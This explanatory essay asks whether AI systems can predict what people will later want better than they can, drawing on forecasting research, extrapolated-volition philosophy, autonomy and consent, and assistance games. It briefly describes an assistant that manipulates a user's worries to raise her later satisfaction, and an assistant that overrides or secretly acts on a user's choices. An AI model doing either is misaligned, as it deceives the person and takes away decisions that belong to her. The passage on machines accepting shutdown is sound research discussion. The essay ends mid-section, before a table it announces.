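# Can AI systems predict what people will come to want better than people can?

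## What it means to predict a later preference

Predicting a preference means saying what a person will choose, enjoy or value at some later time. People do this for themselves whenever they sign a lease or pick a degree. Recommender systems do it for their users, usually by collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar records. Researchers now give large language models the same task. Psychologists have long studied how well people predict their own feelings, a skill they call affective forecasting. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, now have reason to ask whether machines can do better, because some proposals would have an AI serve what people will want instead of what they want today.

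### Four things one might predict

Suppose a final-year medical student in the United States has interviewed at several hospitals for a residency, the three to seven years of specialist training that follow medical school. She must now send a ranking of them to the national program that matches students with hospitals. Her current preference is what she wants now, as her words or choices show it. The ranking is a good record of that preference because the matching procedure gives her almost no reason to misreport it. Her later preference is what she will want at a stated later time, such as three years into the training.

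A forecaster could predict a doctor's later choice, such as whether she would pick the same hospital again or has left for another specialty. The forecaster could instead predict a later feeling or rating, such as how happy she says she is, or a later value or attitude, such as how much prestige matters to her compared with time at home. Or the forecaster could predict her reflective preference, which is what she would want if she were well informed and had thought carefully, whether or not that ever happens.

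Evidence from this same decision suggests that someone who predicts one of these well will not necessarily predict the others well. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings and asked how happy they expected to be at each of their top four programs. When a student expected to be happier at one program than at another, she had also ranked it higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Her answers about how close each program would bring her to the best possible life matched her ranking more often, 80% of the time. Prestige and the wishes of a partner counted for more in the rankings than in expected happiness, and social life counted for less. Some students knowingly preferred a program where they did not expect to be happiest. Poor foresight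 cannot explain this gap, because they gave both answers at nearly the same time, with the same beliefs.

People's choices match what they expect to make them feel better more often in some decisions than in others. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices, such as one between a job with more sleep and a job with more pay. On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them better off in 83% of cases, but the figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95%. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled important decisions in the respondents' own lives. A system that predicted choices perfectly could therefore be wrong about feelings most often in important decisions.

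What people choose can also differ from what they value. The "For You" feed on X ranks posts by how likely a user is to reply to them, repost them or linger over them, so it predicts a kind of choice. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used a questionnaire to measure 715 users' values and compared these with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people respond to what angers them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let users set weights on the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

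The reflective preference is harder still. Benjamin and colleagues define preferences as the choices people would make under idealized conditions, and call them "never directly observable". They studied residency choices because students deliberate over them for months with plenty of advice, which may be as close as ordinary life gets to those conditions. A later choice can stand in for a reflective preference only to the extent that the person was informed and thought it through.

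Official registers record life events almost without error, but using these events instead of questionnaires gives only indirect evidence of what people wanted. A forecast can correctly predict that someone will want a child and still be wrong about whether they have one. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a challenge to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Their paper, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, describes how chance affects the outcome. One couple may conceive in the first month of trying and an otherwise identical couple in the third year. Some pregnancies end in loss, and contraception sometimes fails. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, by the estimates they use. Of 337 partnered women who said they expected no further child, 12 had one anyway. Partners may also disagree,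 and *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences* suggests that people may then end up with fewer children than they wanted.

### How to score a forecast

Film ratings are the simplest example of what the usual measures capture. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the film site MovieLens, treats a rating as the sum of four parts: the film's general appeal, how generously the person rates films, how well this film suits this person, and noise from the occasion, such as mood and company. A forecast made before the occasion cannot account for the noise.

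Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Average error is the average number of stars by which forecasts miss, whether too high or too low. A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, guessing exactly one star too high for every film gives a perfect correlation but an average error of a full star. If most ratings fall near three and a half stars, guessing that number every time may give a small average error, even though it doesn't distinguish one film from another.

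Ordering accuracy measures how often a forecast correctly orders two films that the same person later rated differently. Random guessing scores 50%. Because the measure compares only ratings by the same person, it isn't affected by how generously that person rates films in general. By contrast, a correlation across many people can be fairly high even if the forecaster knows only who tends to give high ratings.

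None of these measures shows by itself whether a forecaster has foreseen a change. The forecaster's results must also be compared with those of a no-change forecast, which predicts that a person will later want exactly what they want now. If 18 of 100 preferences change, a forecaster who always predicts no change is right 82 times but misses all 18 changes.

The number 18 is realistic. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected longitudinal data, meaning repeated records of the same people over time, from 160 participants over 13 weeks. Each participant named an experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. (That is a share of events, and a looser definition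 of change would give a higher one.)

We can compare the no-change forecaster with one who names 20 preferences as likely to change and is right about 9 of them, and with another who predicts that every preference will change.

| Forecaster | Right out of 100 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no change" | 82 | none named | 0% | 0 |
| Names 20, right about 9 | 80 | 45% | 50% | 0.47 |
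| Says everything will change | 18 | 18% | 100% | 0.31 |

Precision is the share of the named changes that happened, and recall is the share of the actual changes that the forecaster named. The F1 score is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), so it stays low unless both are reasonably high. The second forecaster found half the changes and has a higher F1 score than the first, despite lower accuracy. F1 also depends on how common changes are, which makes scores from different populations hard to compare. If 50 preferences in 100 changed, the forecaster who says that everything will change would score 0.67 with no more insight than before.

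*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) puts a language model through a demanding test. The researchers surveyed the same US adults three times about the economy and compared the model's predictions for each person with "persistence", the forecast that the person's views wouldn't change. They also compared the predictions with a rule that moves extreme answers back toward the average, and with 1,000 placebo runs that swapped personal profiles among respondents who had started out with similar views. The placebo runs test whether the model's accuracy depends on information about the individual. Views of the economy are attitudes more than preferences, but the same method works for preferences.

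A changed answer may not reflect a changed want. Test-retest agreement, or how closely a person's answers match when they are asked the same question twice, helps to separate the two. On MovieLens, Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings correlated 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the comparisons twice in every session. Over at most two weeks, the 404 participants who completed three or more sessions changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, more often when the comparison was hard. Some may have reconsidered, and others may have been tired. If 10 answers in 100 would change within an hour and 18 differ two weeks later,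 many of those 18 changes are probably noise that a forecaster shouldn't be blamed for missing.

### What a fair contest requires

A self-forecast is a person's own prediction of their later preference, feeling or choice. A fair comparison with a model's prediction requires that both predictions be made at the same time, about the same people and the same target, and that neither forecaster influence the outcome. Data from a live website can violate these conditions in ways that are easy to miss.

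A fair comparison of human and AI predictions must use the same people and items. MovieLens members made 26,020 guesses about how they would rate films they said they had not seen, but only 551 of those guesses were followed by a usable rating. People watch what they expect to like, and members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars but 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. Scoring the members on those 551 guesses and a recommender on its whole catalog would compare them on different films, so Chen and colleagues scored every forecaster on the same 551 pairings of member and film. The forecasters must also predict the same outcome, because comparing a person's forecast of enjoyment with a model's forecast of clicks can't show which predicts better.

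MovieLens stored ratings in US Central time and guesses in Coordinated Universal Time, five or six hours apart, so a rating entered shortly after a guess would appear to precede it. The models also needed all the data the site had when the member made the guess. Predictions from one standard recommender, trained on monthly snapshots, had a correlation of 0.42 with the later ratings, and adding each member's latest ratings raised it to 0.54. Leaving those ratings out would have biased the comparison in the humans' favor. Language models can have an unfair advantage over humans, because their training text may already describe the outcome. To guard against this, the consumer-confidence researchers ran their survey after the model's knowledge cutoff.

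The hardest condition to meet is that the prediction must not influence the later preference. People shift their own ratings toward a predicted rating shown on the screen, and someone who has stated a guess may stick to it. Chen and colleagues excluded all 284 first ratings that members entered within a day of guessing. Of these, 202 came within half an hour, too soon for the member to have watched a feature film. They also found 238 guesses about films that members had rated at least a month earlier, then forgotten and reported as unseen. The guesses could not have influenced those earlier ratings. Predictions about careers and treatments can rarely be checked this way, and a student who has told everyone that she will love surgery has some reason to make it come true.

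### Which preference a system should serve

Alignment researchers care about these distinctions because a person's current, later and reflective preferences can conflict, and a system can serve any of them. An extrapolated preference is a system's estimate of a person's later or reflective preference, used as a target for action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant must go against either her earlier instruction or her current request. Training it to maximize Alice's later satisfaction does not resolve the conflict, because it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be content in a condition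 that might have horrified her at the start. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider serving what Alice would want if she knew more and thought harder, an approach that coherent extrapolated volition extends to all of humanity. They regard this as a partial solution because it suits changes that come from learning or reasoning, but when a preference drifts or adapts to an addictive environment, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

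There are roughly three views on whether to rely on such estimates. Some people think that models trained on many people's records can predict what a person will want better than that person can, and that AI systems should use these predictions. Others think a system should ask people, because they know things about themselves that no record contains. A more skeptical view is that there is often no settled later preference to predict, because experience, and sometimes the system itself, helps shape what the person comes to want.

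## The case for trusting models and extrapolating preferences

The argument for having AI systems act on extrapolated preferences depends both on the factual claim that models can predict a person's preferences better than the person can and on a claim about what it means to help someone. Suppose the medical student ranks a hospital first because she wrongly believes that its residents get enough sleep. Sending her there would satisfy her ranking without giving her the job she was trying to get. A system that knew the real hours would help her more by acting on the ranking she would have made if she had known them.

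The case requires both claims. Even a perfect forecast that someone will crave something is no reason to satisfy the craving, and a system can't use an ideal of informed preference unless it can estimate what the informed person would want.

### Learning from other people's records

Psychologists compared formulas with expert judgment long before language models existed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which professionals and statistical rules had predicted the same things about people's health or behavior. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while the professionals did substantially better in 6–16%. Experience gave the professionals no clear advantage. A common explanation is that a rule gives the same fact the same weight every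 time, whereas a person's weighting varies with their mood or the last case they saw. People may be just as inconsistent when they judge themselves, but these studies didn't test that, because the professionals were judging someone else.

An experiment on speed dating comes closer to self-forecasting. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked female undergraduates to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a male student. Some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his hometown and favorite movie. Others saw only how another woman had rated her enjoyment of a date with him, from 1 to 100. After predicting, each woman saw the information the other group had been given, so both groups knew the same things before the date. The women who had predicted from a stranger's rating were off by about half as much,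 according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.

The experiment was small. Time reported 33 women and the paper's abstract reports 25, presumably because the abstract leaves out the first woman to meet each of the eight men, who only supplied a rating. A second experiment, with 88 students, found the same pattern in their feelings about being evaluated by a peer. Participants and independent judges had expected information about the event to be more useful than another person's reaction.

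Gilbert concluded in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. This is plausible when people react alike. A man who bores one student will probably bore the next, so one student's rating is useful to another. One surgeon's happiness is much weaker evidence about whether a particular student would enjoy surgery. Collaborative filtering reduces this problem because it draws on many people's ratings. The women in both groups made their own forecasts, so the experiment supports using better evidence, whether a person or an AI makes the forecast.

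Two studies from the 2010s became standard evidence that computers could use such records to judge a person more accurately than people who knew them. *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire. Predictions based on the pages they had "liked" on Facebook correlated with their answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgments. Because accuracy was measured against the volunteers' own answers, this comparison couldn't show that the predictions were more accurate than the volunteers' views of themselves. The computer's scores did predict some life outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings did, but those self-ratings were personality scores, not forecasts of the volunteers' own futures.

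In *Making Sense of Recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested predictions of which jokes a person would find funny, a task that should have favored humans. A recommender system still predicted better than strangers, friends or family members. People remained reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood better how other humans make recommendations. Both studies used systems that are simple by current standards, so supporters of extrapolation can reasonably treat the results as a lower bound on what models can do.

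A more recent study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), examined preferences between whole lives. It started with 28 short biographies of fictional people, covering their work, family, friendships and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, then showed pairs of these lives to about 2,900 Americans and asked which they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers published any of the human results.

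Two people shown the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. The model matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. It did better partly because it answered less randomly. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the model. They also estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86–92% of pairs.

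The model also traded one good against another roughly as people did. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life and avoiding hardship at work, in income terms, within 50% of how people valued them. But in those same answers, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

These results are better evidence about the typical American than about any individual. The researchers also gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, money and work. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve. They warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do.

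When 2,051 respondents saw one of their pairs again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time, so their own earlier answer predicted their later one better than the model did. This is another reason for caution, although the respondents had already read and answered the identical question, an advantage nobody has when facing a new kind of decision. A repeated answer is also not a self-forecast, and none of these model studies compared the model with the person's own forecast. In these studies, the models beat friends, relatives and strangers. To argue that models can also beat the person, supporters add evidence that people often misjudge their own later feelings, or cite the rare direct comparisons, such as the one on MovieLens.

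### What an informed self would want

Even if models do predict better, we need a reason to give a person's informed preference more weight than their actual one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, when it contains bleach. Handing him the glass would satisfy his current preference but poison him. Since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874, philosophers have considered the idea that a person's good is what they would desire if they foresaw the consequences of their options.

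Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes one way to extrapolate preferences. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant available information to mind. For example, a student who longs to work at a famous hospital might lose that desire after repeatedly imagining the working week there, or she might keep it.

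A fully informed person has different needs from an uninformed one, so it is a mistake simply to copy what the informed person wants. Someone planning to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and wouldn't want to look. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines an ordinary person, A, and a version of him, A+, with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position. The medical student's informed counterpart might well want the student to visit another hospital, even though the counterpart has no need to visit one.

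This theory is appealing for anyone designing an AI assistant. The standard still comes from the student, since her adviser is a version of her and not a doctor or philosopher with different tastes. The theory also allows that she can be wrong about what would be good for her. At least in principle, a system could start with her desires, correct her beliefs, and estimate what she would then recommend to herself.

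David Enoch doubts that correcting a person's desires makes sense if those desires are what make things good for them. He compares the correction to charging a watch's battery, which helps because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a charged watch would be no more accurate than one with a flat battery. Similarly, if there is no independent fact about a person's good for their desires to get right, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires.

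The philosopher David Sobel replies with an analogy to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would cleanse the person's palate between flavors and make sure they were equally hungry for each. The tester doesn't need to believe that there is a correct favorite beyond the person's own liking. The precautions ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that information plays the same role by ensuring that people's desires respond to what their options would really be like. This reply works well for the bleach and for the student who is wrong about sleep. It gives less support to the idea that an adviser should also be calmer or kinder than the person being advised, since those changes go beyond correcting the person's beliefs about the options.

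Connie Rosati raised a different worry in 1995, about authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A self transformed by total knowledge might not still have that connection. Rosati also argues that these theories identify people with their current motivations, although they may hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. For example, a doctor might crave status and wish she didn't, and more information might only make her better at pursuing it. Beaulieu (1997) replies that her ideals are among her motivations too, so a full account of what moves her would include them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the informed doctor would side with the ideal or the craving.

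### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, turned similar ideas into a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The AI would model how Fred makes decisions, change the model in specified ways, and see what Fred would then choose.

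Two of the changes concern Fred's thinking and don't require him to have different goals. If he "knew more", he would ask for box B. The other change is that he "thought faster", which includes thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find and prefer a much simpler method after another week's thought.

The next change goes further by having the AI consider what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished he were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once he was free of hatred, as he wishes to be, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of his volition. This partly answers the doctor's problem, because it gives weight to people's ideals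 for themselves. The AI would also have to model people as if they "had grown up farther together", because much of what anyone comes to value depends on arguments and relationships with others.

The remaining steps combine the results for everyone. Yudkowsky would have the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. People's extrapolated wishes would also determine which of their desires to count, and could replace the whole procedure with something else. Yudkowsky therefore calls the procedure an initial step, meant to find out what humanity would want such a system to be, if it wanted one at all.

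Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways extrapolation might fail to give a clear answer. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when they would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

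All three weaken the case for acting, but much less when the AI would only be preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it all. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down safely, rather than guess.

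Yudkowsky is far more restrictive about ordinary help between people. In his view, a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, presents it as a goal for an autonomous superintelligence, and only for developers who are extremely confident they can align such a system with complicated targets. The original proposal therefore gives little support to an everyday assistant that overrides its user because it has predicted what she will later think, and more to one that tells her the diamond is in the other box.

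### Whether one person has one informed self

An AI might have to extrapolate each person's wishes separately before it could combine everyone's. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this single-person version Personal CEV, after Yudkowsky's CEV proposal. They note that Personal CEV is a method for finding out what is good for someone, so it can be useful even if it sometimes fails. A single case with no sensible answer is a serious problem for a philosophical theory like Railton's, which is meant to define what a person's good is.

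They then test it against objections that Sobel had raised in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), fifteen years before he defended idealization. Sobel argued that defining well-being by fully informed preferences was unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes over time. An informed version of the student at 25 might tell her to choose surgery, while an informed version of her at 60 might tell her to choose a job with more time at home. Favoring either version seems arbitrary, and averaging their views requires a way to compare how strongly they hold them.

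Sobel also argued that people have to live some lives in order to judge them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A person who has spent thirty years as a surgeon can't find out what thirty years as a monk would have been like for someone who had never operated. An adviser who lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and recovered all the memories at the end might still judge badly. Remembering a monk's contentment while also having a surgeon's ambitions may be quite unlike having felt it, and recovering so many lives at once might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, used to near-perfect knowledge, might see the ordinary person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

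Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, instead of one adviser who has lived every life. Some of these versions would then vote and bargain over what to recommend. None of them has to forget anything, and both younger and older selves have a say. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the worry about a contemptuous adviser may remain. They also see new problems: no member could compare all the lives, and a badly chosen parliament might consist mostly of versions whose experiences had driven them insane. A reader asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it solves the problem of comparing welfare between people. A vote produces a decision without showing that it is what the person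 would want.

Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, questioned whether an adviser should have to live a life to judge it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he didn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. He thought the adviser should use his current values, including his concern for his future selves, to judge accurate descriptions of possible experiences. This approach protects people from having their values changed by whatever they are exposed to. It also loses some of the appeal of informed preferences, because parenthood or a religious life may change people's values in ways they would be glad of but couldn't have judged beforehand.

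Others reject Sobel's demand for a flawless judge. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarizes the debate and points out that almost any ethical theory would fail if it had to be right in every possible case. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people can rank ice creams without being sure about every pair. This is a strong reply for someone designing a system, because the student can avoid the hospital where she would be miserable without a complete ordering of every life open to her.

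A harder problem is that there is more than one way to become "fully informed." The student might become a different adviser depending on whether she learned about hospice care or surgery first. Someone must also decide how much she should value consistency when her intuitions conflict with her principles, and whether she should reflect alone or argue with others. Facts about the world don't settle these choices. Her present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, and asking what she would think of them after ideal reflection is circular, because we would first have to know which kind of reflection is ideal.

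Supporters can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar answers, though nothing guarantees it. They can also accept that some questions have no answer. One reader of Gwern's summary suggested that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If nearly all informed versions of the student would reject a hospital that lies about its hours, a system has good reason to warn her. But if those versions split between surgery and psychiatry, the system has no extrapolated preference to serve, so the choice is hers.

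## The case for asking people themselves

If a system leaves the choice to the medical student only when her informed selves disagree, it treats her as a tiebreaker. Some people would give her a larger role because they think she is the best source of information about what she will want. Others think the decision is hers even if she isn't the best source. Many believe both, but if a model could predict what she will want better than she can, the first claim would be false and the second could still be true.

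### Knowledge that leaves no record

The argument about information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) answered people who thought a central authority could run an economy. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts are scattered among the people who come across them, and they keep changing. Hayek thought such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. He concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it, or at least take an active part in them.

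Chen and colleagues apply the argument to films. A MovieLens member may love a director whose films she has never rated, or may have disliked a trailer. The site can't learn this unless she reports it. Similarly, the medical student may plan to move closer to her father, or may have wanted for years to try psychiatry without telling anyone. A record of what she has done won't contain a wish she has never acted on. MovieLens members' guesses contained information that the recommenders lacked, but members left 98.8% of the site's 3.0 million prompts for guesses unanswered.

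Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is eroding Hayek's premise. A local shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data. A Khaleej Times op-ed, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, takes Hayek's argument to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle this kind of knowledge. That seems too strong for the ice cream habit, which shows up in purchases. It is more plausible if the customer decided this morning to give up sugar, because no purchase reflects that yet. If she mentioned the decision to a chatbot, the system would have this information because she had told it.

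### What people know about their own futures

Economists have tested whether people know things about their own futures that a well-informed outsider doesn't. Insurers are a useful example of such an outsider because they have a financial motive to predict what will happen to their customers and collect a lot of data to do it. If people's own estimates of a risk still help predict the outcome after researchers account for that data, those people have private information.

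Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, used a survey that followed older Americans from 1993 to 2008. It asked people aged 65 and over how likely they were, as a percentage, to move to a nursing home within five years. Hendren compared their answers with what happened, accounting for the health and demographic information that insurers use, including a memory test. Among people whom insurers would refuse to cover under their guidelines, such as those who had had a stroke, the answers helped predict who would enter a nursing home. Answers to similar questions helped predict disability and death among people whom insurers would reject for disability and life insurance. Among people whom insurers would accept, Hendren found no significant private information about any of the three risks.

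Hendren's explanation is that there is one way to be healthy but many ways to be sick that an insurer can't observe. An insurer can find out that a woman has had a stroke, but it has more trouble finding out whether her children will look after her, whether she is willing to do physical therapy, or how much she wants to go on living independently. The last two are partly matters of preference. The survey didn't establish which of these facts influenced people's answers, but people could report facts like these, and a medical file probably wouldn't include them.

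People can also partly predict whether they will lose their jobs. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, analyzed 26,640 answers to a question about the chance of losing one's job in the next 12 months. After he accounted for industry, occupation, pay, time in the job and demographics, people whose stated chance was 10 percentage points higher were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs. One company began selling insurance against job loss in 2008 and stopped the next year. Industry consultants said the buyers "know their situation better than an insurance company might".

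As percentages, the same answers were far too high. People gave themselves a 15.7% chance of losing their job on average, but only 3.1% lost it. Some may have been too pessimistic, but Hendren points out that careless or imprecise answers also tend to push the average up when an event is rare. The answers still help show who is at higher risk, even though anyone who took them literally would greatly overestimate that risk. Hartmann and Leth-Petersen (2024), in *Subjective unemployment expectations and (self-)insurance*, linked survey answers to administrative records and also found that people's expectations helped to predict later unemployment.

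The study closest to the medical student's position is *Opportunity Unraveled* (Herbst and Hendren, 2021). It uses a 2012 survey that asked more than 20,000 first-year college students about their chances of graduating, expected occupation and expected salary, then followed them up five years later. Their expectations helped to predict whether they finished their degree, found work and repaid their loans, and how much they earned, even after the researchers accounted for many facts about the students and their colleges. Herbst and Hendren estimate that students already knew about half of what would make their later incomes differ.

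This research supports asking people because it shows that their answers add information to an outsider's data. It doesn't show that people predict better than a model. The outsiders in these studies didn't have people's messages or a modern language model to read them, and such data might reveal some private knowledge. Hendren found, for example, that households spent 2.7% less on food in the one to two years before a job loss, while the person was still employed. A system with access to grocery bills might have detected that drop. The studies also concern events, most of which people don't choose, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people know what they will want.

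### The right to be wrong

The argument that people should have authority over their own choices doesn't depend on their being good at predicting what they will want. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), argues that adults should be free to make choices that mainly affect themselves. Others may advise them, even when the advice is unwelcome, but may not force them to act for their own good. Mill excludes children and accepts that people who harm themselves often hurt those close to them. He would allow society to step in when someone breaks a definite obligation, such as supporting a family.

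Several of his reasons are about knowledge and motive. A person usually cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of her. An AI that knew her well and was loyal to her would weaken all of these reasons.

Mill's remaining reason is less vulnerable. He says that the errors a person makes against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him". Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, he argues that people develop their judgment only by making choices, which suggests that they would lose some of that development if others chose for them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar point in their economic model. A café manager who owns her store and ovens has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes than one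 whose head office owns them, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she and the franchise fell out. Similarly, a person may put less effort into finding out what she likes if a system will choose for her.

Still, this claim about which harm is greater could be false in a particular case. Suppose the student is about to make a disastrous choice, and her assistant could prevent it just by leaving one hospital off a list. Interfering would then do less harm than letting her make the mistake. Anyone who thinks the assistant should still show her the full list needs to argue that the choice belongs to her, not only that interference tends to do more harm than good.

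A right to err is different from a claim to know best. A history of bad self-forecasts is evidence against the student if she says she knows what will make her happy, but not if she says the decision is hers. She can even agree that the model is probably right. Her right means that others may not take the decision away from her, though her choice may still be a bad one and they are free to say so.

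Consent has a similar role. Even if a model predicts with near certainty that a patient would agree to an operation, a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs him. The prediction is evidence about what the patient would say, whereas his consent is an act that gives the surgeon permission. The patient can also attach conditions to his consent or withdraw it. If he is unconscious, a prediction may be the best guide available, but only because he can't decide for himself. If an assistant secretly submitted exactly the ranking the student would have chosen, she would get the same job, but the assistant would have committed her to years of work without her agreement.

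### Why an uncertain machine would ask

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a way to design machines that defer to people. He suggests that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behavior. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already put this idea into mathematical form in 2016, as what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine both do well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what she says and does.

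Suppose the student's assistant has prepared a ranking that puts a surgical program first. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that submitting this ranking would be good for the student by her own standards, scored as a gain of 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, scored as a loss of 10. Submitting it without asking is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows her the ranking first, and she approves it only if it is good, the result is a gain of 10 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, so asking is worth 6 points on average.

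More generally, let U be the value of a plan to the person, which the machine doesn't know. Acting is worth the expected value E[U]. If she always answers correctly, asking her is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she blocks the plan whenever U is negative. Asking is then never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is better than both whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this reasoning to show that such a machine would let a person switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad for her.

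The incentive depends on how confident the machine is and how reliable the person is. The table shows the average value of each approach for the student's ranking, ignoring the time it takes her to answer.

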